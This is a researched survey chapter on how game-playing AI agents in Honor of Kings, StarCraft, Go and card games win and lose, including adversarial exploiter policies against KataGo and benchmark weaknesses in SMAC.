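Honor of Kings is a five-on-five mobile game with heroes, lanes and towers, much like Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes it as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities per hero and shorter matches. Tencent, its publisher, built an agent that could play 40 of the game's 101 heroes in 2020, compared with OpenAI Five's 17.

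With 40 heroes there are about 214 billion possible pairings of line-ups, almost 44,000 times as many as with 17. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Tencent's paper on the agent, describes how the company trained it in three stages (MOBA, for multiplayer online battle arena, is the name for this type of game):

1. Tencent divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate "teacher" network on each. Within a group, the same five heroes always played the other five. Tencent used records of human matches to choose teams that were about equally strong.
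2. A single "student" network then played these same match-ups and learned to choose the actions that the teachers would have chosen.
3. The student continued with self-play, using random line-ups from all 40 heroes.

The whole process took 336 hours. For comparison, Tencent trained another agent on random line-ups from the start. After 480 hours, it was still 400 Elo points below the level that a ten-hero agent reached, which means it would win about one game in eleven against an opponent at that level. With 20 heroes, random line-ups worked but took a third longer than the staged method. This suggests one reason OpenAI struggled to expand to 25 heroes, although Dota 2 is a more complicated game.

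OpenAI Five's exhaustive drafting search is impractical with 40 heroes, so Tencent used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising sequences of picks instead of all of them. One network, trained on 30 million samples from self-play, predicts which of two finished line-ups will win. Another estimates how good an unfinished draft is, so the search doesn't have to follow every draft to its end.

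Drafting well made a big difference. In games between copies of the agent, the side that drafted with tree search won 86% of the time against a side that picked heroes at random, and 68% against one that always picked the available hero with the highest win rate. Some of the agent's success against humans may therefore come from its drafting, which is part of the game but a separate skill from playing a given line-up well.

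From February to April 2020, the agent played weekly matches against professional teams and won 40 of 42. Tencent encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches.

Tencent then opened the agent to the public for the first five days of May. Only players at about the game's highest rank could take part. They could play as often as they liked, and winners received a title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

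These results make it very unlikely that the agent depended on one line-up, because opponents could choose from 40 heroes and the large number of matches must have included many different teams. But the agent had trained on all 40, and nobody could pick any of the other 61, so the tests don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar hero.

The public match results also don't show whether players found a reliable way to beat the agent. It lost 14,767 matches, and a few players may have won many of them, as one team did against OpenAI Five. A daily decline in the agent's win rate would suggest a trick was spreading, but Tencent's paper gives only the total.

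Speed probably gave the agent only a small advantage. It responded in 193 milliseconds and averaged 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top players. It exceeded 300 actions per minute 5% of the time, while the humans did so 4% of the time. Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, though, it received exact numbers from the game instead of a picture, so it never had to judge an enemy's health or distance by eye.

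The agent also seldom opened as human teams normally do, by spreading certain types of hero over the three lanes. A professional coach told Tencent that the agent's way of dividing resources was "a bit weird but effective", and that his players collected slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game after trying parts of it. If humans can benefit from copying the agent's plans, those plans don't depend entirely on superhuman control. However, the evidence is one coach's impression of a slight improvement, reported in the developer's own paper.

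Later research on the game doesn't always use such a wide pool. *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (2026) tests small agents with two possible heroes in each of three positions, which gives eight line-ups. That is enough to compare agents, but it leaves most of the game's variety untested. *MOBA-VL* (2026) trains a model on about 1,000 minutes of human play and additional data. The model plays live matches from screenshots, so it can't win by reading exact numbers from the game.

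### When the hero changes

One-on-one experiments show how badly an agent can do outside the match-ups it trained on. In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) released a research version of the game with 20 heroes, which makes 400 pairings of a player's hero and an opponent's. Their agents use the network design from Tencent's earlier one-on-one project, *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

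They trained an agent to play the hero Diaochan against a scripted bot that also played Diaochan and was about as good as a beginner. The agent won 90% of these games, but its win rate fell sharply when the bot switched to other heroes. It never won against two of them, Pei Qinhu and Shangguan Wan'er. The agent also did much worse when it played a different hero itself, since the same button then triggers a different ability.

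The researchers then trained an agent against five opposing heroes instead of one and tested it against all 20. It did better than the original agent in every match-up. Combining five separately trained agents into one network helped about as much. More varied training therefore helped the agents generalize, but they still did better against some heroes than others.

Wei and colleagues also trained an agent against another agent instead of the bot. Agent A had learned to beat the bot. They froze it and trained agent B only to beat A, with both playing Diaochan:

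| Match | Win rate of the first-named player |
| --- | --- |
| A against the bot | 91% (± 3) |
| B against A | 100% (± 0) |
| B against the bot | 81% (± 25) |

A won 91% of its games against the bot but lost every game to B, so its exploitability is about 0.5, the highest possible value. Wei and colleagues conclude that B had overfitted to A's weaknesses, because B did worse than A against the bot. The difference in average win rate is small compared with the spread in B's results, but that spread suggests that B was much less reliable.

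They recommend comparing agents by Elo rating. Agent A was rated 2,372 and agent B 1,186. The usual formula predicts that A would win 99.9% of games against B, but A lost all of them.

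## StarCraft contests that fixed scripts can win

Contest results can depend on the opponents as much as agent A's results did in Wei and colleagues' experiment. In 2017 a hand-written program with a few early attacks won a major competition for StarCraft programs. Agents that cannot see the battle win many of the scenarios in a popular StarCraft II test for learning agents.

### How a worker-light rush works

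The competition uses StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion to the original game. The most extreme Zerg rush in Brood War is the four-pool, named after the four workers a player starts with and the Spawning Pool, the building a player needs to produce zerglings.

1. The four workers gather minerals. The player makes no more workers, although a normal opening keeps adding them.
2. As soon as the player can afford a Spawning Pool, one worker turns into it.
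3. The other three workers keep mining to pay for the first zerglings.
4. Each larva at the Zerg base produces two zerglings. The base has three larvae ready, so the player gets six zerglings at once.
5. The zerglings run to the enemy base and attack, ideally before the opponent has any soldiers. More follow as the minerals come in.

According to Liquipedia's *Zergling*, a pair of zerglings costs as much as one Marine, the basic Terran soldier. Liquipedia's *Terran Counter to 4 Pool* explains that a Terran defender has to hold off the zerglings with workers until the first Marine appears. On a large map, the zerglings take longer to find and reach the enemy, which gives the defender more time. If the first waves fail, the attacker has almost no economy left and usually loses.

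A human who sees a zergling rush coming can improvise a defence, but a hand-written program defends well only if its programmer wrote rules for recognising the rush and deciding how many workers should fight. A program that sends too few workers loses the game, while sending too many against a small attack stops it from gathering resources.

### ZZZKBot at the 2017 AIIDE competition

The AIIDE competition, named after the conference that hosts it, has run every year since 2010. Churchill and Kelly (2017), in *2017 Starcraft AI Competition*, report that 28 programs entered that year. Each played every other program 110 times with fog of war on, and the organisers ranked them by the share of games they won. These were the top six:

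| Place | Program | Race | Win rate | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ZZZKBot | Zerg | 83.11% | 1 |
| 2 | PurpleWave | Protoss | 82.35% | 1 |
| 3 | Iron | Terran | 81.52% | 1 |
| 4 | cpac | Zerg | 71.01% | 13 |
| 5 | Microwave | Zerg | 70.86% | 1 |
| 6 | CherryPi | Zerg | 69.08% | 8 |

ZZZKBot has four rushes: the four-pool, faster zerglings, Hydralisks (which shoot from a distance) and Mutalisks (which fly). It never builds a second base. Its programmer, Chris Coxe, called it "a cheesy N-trick pony" in *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition*, a survey of entrants, and said its only strength was that many other programs couldn't stop such attacks. He also said it had almost no unit control in combat beyond choosing targets. Precise control, the usual objection to AlphaStar's first wins, therefore can't explain ZZZKBot's success.

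It finished ahead of more elaborate programs. PurpleWave had aggressive, economic and cheesy strategies, and simulated battles before deciding whether to fight. CherryPi came from Facebook's AI research group and had a team of eight, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's first AI bot for StarCraft Brood War lost*. CherryPi chose its overall plan from a fixed list and, unlike AlphaStar, was not a trained agent. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues describe it in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* as a set of modules that its developers could later replace with learned ones.

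A well-known cheese should fail, but only against programs that somebody has rewritten to counter it. Other programmers could have prepared for ZZZKBot, which had competed since 2015, because the AIIDE rules require every entrant to publish its source code. However, six of the 28 entries were old programs that the organisers had carried over from 2016 without an update. Coxe could also read his opponents' code, and he had set ZZZKBot to use particular rushes against particular opponents, which it recognised by name.

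### How the field affects the value of a rush

In this format, a program's win rate is close to a plain average over its 27 opponents, so beating a weak program more reliably counts as much as improving against a strong one. Take two invented programs in a field of 20 weak opponents and seven strong ones:

| Program | Against the 20 weak | Against the 7 strong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
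| Rusher | 95% | 50% | 83.3% |
| All-rounder | 85% | 70% | 81.1% |
| Rusher, after the weak programs improve their defence | 85% | 50% | 75.9% |

The rusher finishes ahead although it does much worse against the strong programs. Once the weak programs have learned to defend, it falls behind, even though its own play has not changed.

The organisers of CIG, another annual StarCraft competition, worried about this effect. In 2016 they added a second stage for the better half of the field, so that a program couldn't win just by exploiting weak entries. They dropped the stage the next year because it didn't seem to change the results much. ZZZKBot also won CIG 2017, winning 82% of its games, while the runner-up won 77%.

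It also did well against at least one strong program. Churchill and Kelly list a cycle in which ZZZKBot beat PurpleWave, PurpleWave beat the tenth-placed program, and so on through all the top ten, until seventh-placed McRave beat ZZZKBot. Because so many cycles are possible, first place depends on which programs enter, and a field with more programs like McRave could have produced a different winner.

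### Learning between games

Since 2012, programs in the AIIDE competition have been able to save notes on each game and read them in later rounds. This ability probably decided first place in 2017. Iron, the previous year's winner, didn't learn from earlier games, and its win rate slowly fell. It led until around round 85 of 110, when ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which changed strategies according to past results, overtook it.

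ZZZKBot learned by simple rules that let it try several rushes and settle on one an opponent couldn't stop. After a win, it used the same rush the next time it met that opponent in the same situation, such as the same map and starting position. After a loss, it kept the rush if it had won at least 80% of its games in that situation or had lost no more than four games to that opponent overall. Otherwise it switched to a plan that had worked in a broader set of games, or picked one at random.

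CherryPi based its choices on UCB1, a standard method for balancing what has worked against what it has hardly tried. In its usual form, UCB1 picks the strategy with the highest score

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins with strategy $i$, $n_i$ is the number of games in which the program used it, and $N$ is the total number of games. If one strategy has won 6 of 10 games and another 1 of 2, their scores are 1.30 and 2.08. The program tries the second again, because two games say little about it.

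A rush wins fewer games against a defender that learns. If a rush wins 90% of games against a greedy opening and 20% against a safe one, a defender that always uses the greedy opening loses 99 of 110 games. One that switches to the safe opening after 60 games loses 64, and one that switches after 10 loses 29. Coxe warned that against a slow learner it could take hundreds of games to see that a successful strategy would stop working.

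ZZZKBot didn't need learning to win CIG 2017, though. The version entered there recorded its results but didn't use them, relying on fixed rushes. Learning could easily have decided the result at AIIDE, where less than two percentage points separated the top three programs.

### Humans and later tournaments

Coxe expected ZZZKBot to be useless against people. After CIG 2017, the organisers had it play one game each against a novice, a mid-level player and the professional Byung-Gu Song. It beat the first two and lost to Song. A single game is the best case for a rush, since the human has no chance to adapt. Coxe thought even fairly weak players could beat most programs consistently once a weakness became known.

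Čertický and colleagues describe a human who noticed that a program's unit would chase his zergling whenever the zergling came close. He used this weakness to lead the program's army all over the map while he built up his own. Creep pulling worked in much the same way on OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot.

CherryPi did better in its next big tournament. At the Student StarCraft AI Tournament in the winter of 2017/18, it lost 0–3 to KillerBot, came back through the losers' bracket, and beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues attribute the reversal to CherryPi's experience from the two bots' earlier games. With so few games, luck could also account for much of it.

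By 2018, some programs were trying to anticipate their opponents. *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned* describes how Steamhammer kept up to 100 game records for each opponent and used them to predict the opponent's plan before a game started, though its plan recognition was not very accurate. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* reported on a later AIIDE competition where, as its title indicates, older methods still won.

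Expert players told the organisers that programs had moved from a single rush towards more standard play, with plans for the middle and late game. Most programs still chose a plan at the start and followed it to the end. Since people wrote most of the programs' rules by hand, the results are evidence of what such a contest rewards, but not much evidence of what an agent would learn in training. In AlphaStar's league, for instance, agents dropped early rushes as training went on.

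### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests learning agents. It leaves out the economy, and each agent controls one unit in a short StarCraft II battle. The agents see only what is near their own unit and can't send messages, and they win by destroying the enemy army. Some of the 14 scenarios require a particular trick, such as using six melee fighters to block a narrow corridor against 24 zerglings. By the early 2020s, the best training methods won nearly every game in most scenarios.

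In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents needed to see anything to win StarCraft battles. If a battle always starts the same way and the same moves always have the same effects, a fixed sequence of moves can be the best plan. An agent then only needs to know which unit it controls and how much time has passed.

They trained agents with only this information and compared them with agents that saw the battle as usual. They used two popular training methods, MAPPO and QMIX, but tried QMIX only on scenarios MAPPO hadn't fully solved. The letters in scenario names stand for units, so 2s3z gives each side two Stalkers and three Zealots.

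| Scenarios | How the blind agents did |
| --- | --- |
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | As well as agents that could see |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but well below agents that could see |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Learned nothing with MAPPO, did well with QMIX |
| MMM2 | Did well with QMIX |
| corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy with either method |

The blind agents still had a hint about which enemies were close. SMAC gives every agent, including the blind ones, a list of the actions it can currently take, and attacking an enemy is on the list only if that enemy is in range. The blind agents knew nothing about anyone's health or about enemies out of range.

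Ellis and colleagues also ran a second test without training new fighters. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect at each moment, and they trained another network to reproduce these estimates with all observations blanked out. Its typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and about 15% at its worst. Elapsed time alone was enough to predict fairly well how a battle was going, because the battles unfolded in much the same way.

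The enemy's behaviour helps explain why fixed scripts can win. SMAC's developers said that StarCraft II's built-in AI controlled the enemy at a high difficulty setting. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight imitation of SMAC, questions this because the enemy units behave so simply. Its developers tested randomly acting agents in three scenarios with a fixed random seed, and the rewards were identical across difficulty settings to at least ten decimal places. After also testing without the AI player, they concluded that it never gave the units any orders. The units follow one command in the map file, which tells them to advance to a fixed point and attack whatever they meet.

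A high win rate in 2s3z is therefore good evidence that training found moves that beat this army from this starting position. Such moves can be hard to find, since they may involve several units concentrating fire on one target after another. But the win rate isn't evidence that the agents watch their enemies or adjust to each other, because blind agents, which can't do either, win just as often. That makes blind agents a useful baseline. The result doesn't hold in every scenario, since the blind agents failed in four.

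### What changed in SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 so that memorised moves would fail. Each battle draws its teams at random from three unit types per race. Starting positions are also random. Either the two teams mirror each other, or the enemy surrounds the agents from four directions. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's single sight range and attack range with each unit type's own values, except for a minimum attack range for melee units.

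The blind agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Agents that could see also did much worse than before. Ellis and colleagues describe win rates as roughly even on maps with equal armies and very low where the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 agents against 23 enemies. They trained each method for 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving on several maps at the end, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

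A harder variant limits which enemies the agents can see. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally, but in the recommended setting that agent's teammates cannot see the enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. The variant also removes the list of available actions, which would reveal hidden enemies. Agents struggled to reach even modest win rates, although they came close to solving some of the same maps when they could all see every enemy in range.

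### Changing the opponent

SMACv2 varies the armies and where they start, but the agents still face the same built-in opponent. An agent could learn to handle any mix of units and still depend on enemies that always attack the same way. *MARPO* (2025), which proposes a new training method, says that SMAC's narrow range of opponents causes overfitting, where agents learn habits that work only against the opponent they trained on.

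SMAC-HARD, a 2024 extension of SMAC, replaces the single opponent with several scripted ones and switches between them at random. It also lets researchers train the enemy side. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mixed-opponent versions of three SMAC scenarios, including 2s3z, where blind agents had matched the others. The armies are the same, but a fixed sequence of moves now has to work against several enemy plans. *SLICR* (2026) trains enemy teams, freezes them, and uses them as a population of opponents.

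*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the scenario fixed and changes several aspects of the enemy's behaviour at once. Because the units and map stay the same, any drop in an agent's win rate must come from the new behaviour. In SMACv2, a low score could instead mean that the agent had trouble with unfamiliar teams or positions.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory reliably improved results in only 16 of them, including all 12 scenarios in SMAX, a fast simulator modelled on SMAC. Agents may need memory there to keep track of enemies they can no longer see, which would suggest that the scenarios take some skill. But they may also use memory to count time steps and so replay a memorised sequence.

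Tessera and colleagues also tested whether one agent's observations helped predict a teammate's actions better than the teammate's own observations alone. The extra observations helped in six of the nine SMAX scenarios based on the original SMAC and two of the three based on SMACv2, the same proportion. By this measure, at least with the training methods they used, the redesign didn't make agents depend more on information that only their teammates had.

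## Opponents trained to beat one agent, from KataGo to card games

In a contest like AIIDE, a program's result depends on who else enters. Researchers can test an agent more severely by training an exploiter, a program whose only purpose is to beat that agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their exploiter won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any human, although novices could beat the exploiter.

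### How to train an exploiter

The exploiter learns from games against a frozen copy of the agent, which researchers call the victim, and earns a reward only when it wins. It can't see the victim's network weights. In some experiments it sees only the victim's actions, and in others it can also query the victim's network for the move it would play in any position.

A high win rate alone doesn't reveal a weakness, because with enough computing power anyone could train a better all-round player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore also ask how cheap the exploiter is. For a victim $A$ and a target win rate $q$, their measure can take the form

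$$R_q(A) = \frac{\text{lowest cost of training an agent that beats } A \text{ with probability at least } q}{\text{cost of training } A}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ this is at most 1, since repeating the victim's own training produces an equal opponent. A value far below 1 means that learning to beat the agent takes much less training than learning to play as well as it does. Experiments only give an upper bound, because somebody may later find an exploiter that needs less training.

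An agent trained with relatively little compute, such as OpenAI's Rerun, may win because it is the better player rather than because it exploits a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the exploiter. An exploiter that was simply better at the game would beat the ordinary player too.

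### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that play simple sports. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each exploiter trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

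The exploiter won 86% of its games as the blocker without standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. The exploiter dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical start of a game:

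| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but won almost every game against the exploiter. The exploiter had therefore been winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's network, not by getting in the way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time.

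The method worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The exploiter knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the exploiter, whose win rate fell to around 10%. A new exploiter trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping it. These robots were not especially good at their sports, so their falls could have reflected general weakness. Testing KataGo was a way to check whether a much stronger agent would have the same problem.

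### How the exploiter beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

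The exploiter also searches ahead, but it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, so its search rejects a bad move that only KataGo would answer badly. The exploiter first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have lost every game to the final one. It then moved on to stronger versions with more search.

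The exploiter's first successful trick relied on a scoring technicality. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area containing enemy stones earns no points, even if those stones cannot avoid capture. A game ends when both players pass. The exploiter left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed because it seemed far ahead, and the exploiter passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the exploiter took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule against passing too early, then trained another exploiter against the modified program.

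This one won by capturing a ring of stones, an exploit the researchers call the cyclic attack. In a typical game, it goes like this:

1. The exploiter opens with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 90%.
2. At move 20, the exploiter starts a small group in one quarter of the board that, by normal standards, is already lost.
3. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
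4. From move 74, the exploiter gradually surrounds the ring from outside, which takes more than 100 moves.
5. At move 189, it closes the last escape. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone with a few months' experience might have found.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues found support for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop without affecting who was winning, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

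More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

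Training the exploiter took 14% as much computation as training KataGo by Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later one. Even with that much training, it played Go poorly, ranking around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS. It used KataGo's network to predict people's moves, which the network wasn't suited to, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much. The result completes the cycle they were looking for, in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the exploiter.

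### People can use the exploit too

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the exploit from the exploiter's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, at 100,000 visits each.

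Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, which shows that the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo. The computer exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6% of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine's wins are better evidence of a shared weakness because he could adjust the plan to a new opponent.

Many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found this weakness. Players had only days to study OpenAI Five in Arena, so their failure to find an easy trick is weak evidence that none existed.

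*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued from these results that the strongest programs shouldn't be called superhuman. That depends on what the word means. KataGo plays ordinary games far better than any human, but a competent amateur wouldn't lose the ring of stones.

### Defences and new exploiters

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original exploiter lost all 50 of its games against a version of KataGo with only 32 visits. But after more training, the exploiter won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

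Tseng and colleagues trained new exploiters against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The last column shows the total compute used to train the exploiter as a share of that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Visits per move | New exploiter's win rate | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
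| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The exploiters did better against the May 2024 version than against the December 2023 one, although the May version had trained on ring positions for longer. Each network faced a different exploiter, so this doesn't prove that KataGo became weaker. But there is no sign here that more of this training was making it harder to exploit. Networks newer than May 2024 may do better.

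Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from making a capture it needs. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but became much less effective when KataGo searched more.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier exploiters, but the newest one still beat it. Another exploiter, trained afterwards without ever playing the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did provide some protection. The final KataGo network was also weaker than the original, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits.

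*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, presents this last exploiter's "atari" attack as a new strategy. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research, KataGo's developer replied that it was still a ring attack. If so, the result is worse for the defence, because KataGo had trained on many rings without learning to handle them in general.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one that won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to rings. Training its exploiter took more compute than training the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly. Still, the original exploiter, which had never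 trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an agent that only plays itself may never learn how to respond to a ring.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining the two network types reduced the average probability of falling for the original exploiter's attack from 70% to 24%. However, that attack was already known, and KataGo's own defence also worked well until somebody trained a new exploiter.

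### ByteRL and two-player video games

ByteRL plays collectible card games, in which players choose a deck and then fight with it without seeing the opponent's hand. A version of it beat one of China's ten best players of Hearthstone, a popular game of this kind. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, tested it in Legends of Code and Magic, a simpler game whose 2022 competition it had won by a large margin.

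The researchers trained a network to copy ByteRL's moves from about 110,000 of its self-play games. The copy won 42% of its games against the original. They then improved it by reinforcement learning against a frozen ByteRL. The full game generates a new pool of 120 cards for every match, but they limited training to a fixed set of pools. For comparison, they trained exploiters from scratch.

| Number of card pools | Exploiter that began as a copy | Exploiter trained from scratch |
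| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 90% | 81% |
| 64 | 82% | 78% |
| 128 | 80% | 81% |
| 256 | 80% | 72% |
| 512 | 73% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 42% |

The exploiter won easily when it practised on a few pools, but won barely more than half its games with 1,024. Most runs with few pools stopped early because the exploiter was already winning over 75% of its games, so longer training might have raised its win rates in those runs.

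This is weaker evidence of an exploit than the KataGo result. ByteRL had learned to handle any pool, while the exploiter could specialise in the ones it would meet, so the exploiter may simply have learned to play those decks better. Haluška and Schmid don't report games against a third player, which could have revealed a cycle. ByteRL also chose the exploiter's decks, so the experiment tested only the fighting stage. The experiment does show that ByteRL's play in that stage was far from optimal on those pools.

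Researchers have also used exploiters in faster games. *Reinforcement Learning*, Zihan Ding's 2026 doctoral thesis (not the overview of the same name), includes Nash-DQN-Exploiter, a training method for two-player video games. It also covers FightLadder, a platform for fighting games, and examines agents' exploitability there separately from their Elo ratings. Unlike Go and card games, fighting games require players to react in real time, so an exploiter needs a limit on its reaction speed, or it may win through reflexes that no human opponent has.

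### What carries over to five-player teams

KataGo's defeats show that an agent can play extremely well on average and still lose the same way repeatedly. They aren't direct evidence of how often a team agent in Dota 2 would lose, because Go doesn't involve hidden information, reflexes or teammates.

Some differences would make a team agent harder to exploit. Five players have to coordinate the trap, fog of war may hide whether it is working, and one lost fight may spoil a plan that took half an hour to set up. Fast reactions might also let the agent escape a situation it should have avoided.

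Other differences favour the exploiter. OpenAI Five didn't search ahead, and KataGo was easiest to beat when it played without search. A team game also gives opponents many more ways to create unfamiliar situations. Gleave and colleagues found that their exploiters did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots than between humanoids, and linked this to the smaller number of joint positions that the exploiter could control. The robots also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so the experiment is only weak evidence that more complicated games are easier to attack.

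Training a team of exploiters would take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that takes less, MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which a multi-agent policy fails, without training an opponent. A situation found this way becomes an exploit only if the other team can bring it about. KataGo's exploiter, for example, had to get KataGo to build the ring before capturing it.

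One objection to these tests is that humans also lose to prepared surprises. A professional may fall for a trap that an opponent spent weeks preparing, but will look out for it in the next game. An agent that no longer trains can't adapt like this, so losing a thousand games to the same trick may only show that it wasn't allowed to learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence in which the agent keeps updating while its opponents try to exploit it, which would make the comparison fairer.

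KataGo did learn between versions, but probably less from its losses than a person would. Tseng and colleagues say that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, and that humans can stop its variants about as easily. After more than a year of training on ring positions, KataGo still lost to a larger ring of a different shape.

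## How critics tell a narrow tactic from strategic skill

From OpenAI's Dota 2 bots to KataGo, most game-playing agents have lost to a counter that opponents could repeat. Their own wins came from different sources, and only some of them recovered after more training:

| Agent | Main sources of its advantage | How it lost | Was the counter repeatable? | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
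| OpenAI's one-on-one bot | Execution, a format with one hero | An unexpected item, creep pulling, very early kills | Yes | Countered the item within days; unclear for the rest |
| OpenAI Five, August 2018 | Execution in fights, private couriers, few heroes | Opponents survived the early fights and earned more gold | Yes, in four of five games against professionals | Won its next twelve games |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Execution in fights, few heroes | Split-pushing with invisible heroes | Yes, one team won ten games | Not tested |
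| AlphaStar, winter 2018–19 | Bursts of precise control, a new agent every game | Harassment that kept turning its army round | Yes, within one game | Later agents reached Grandmaster; unclear for this trick |
| AlphaStar, ladder version | Strong economy and control, opponents who couldn't prepare | An unusual cannon rush, invisible units, early rushes | Unknown | Not tested |
| ZZZKBot | A field with many weak defenders | Opponents survived its rushes | Yes | Not a trained agent |
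| SMAC agents | Fixed starting positions, a predictable enemy | Researchers randomised the armies and positions | Yes | Partial recovery, none for blind agents |
| Capture the Flag agents | Fast, accurate tagging, good navigation | Testers avoided their usual routes | Only on a fixed map | Not tested |
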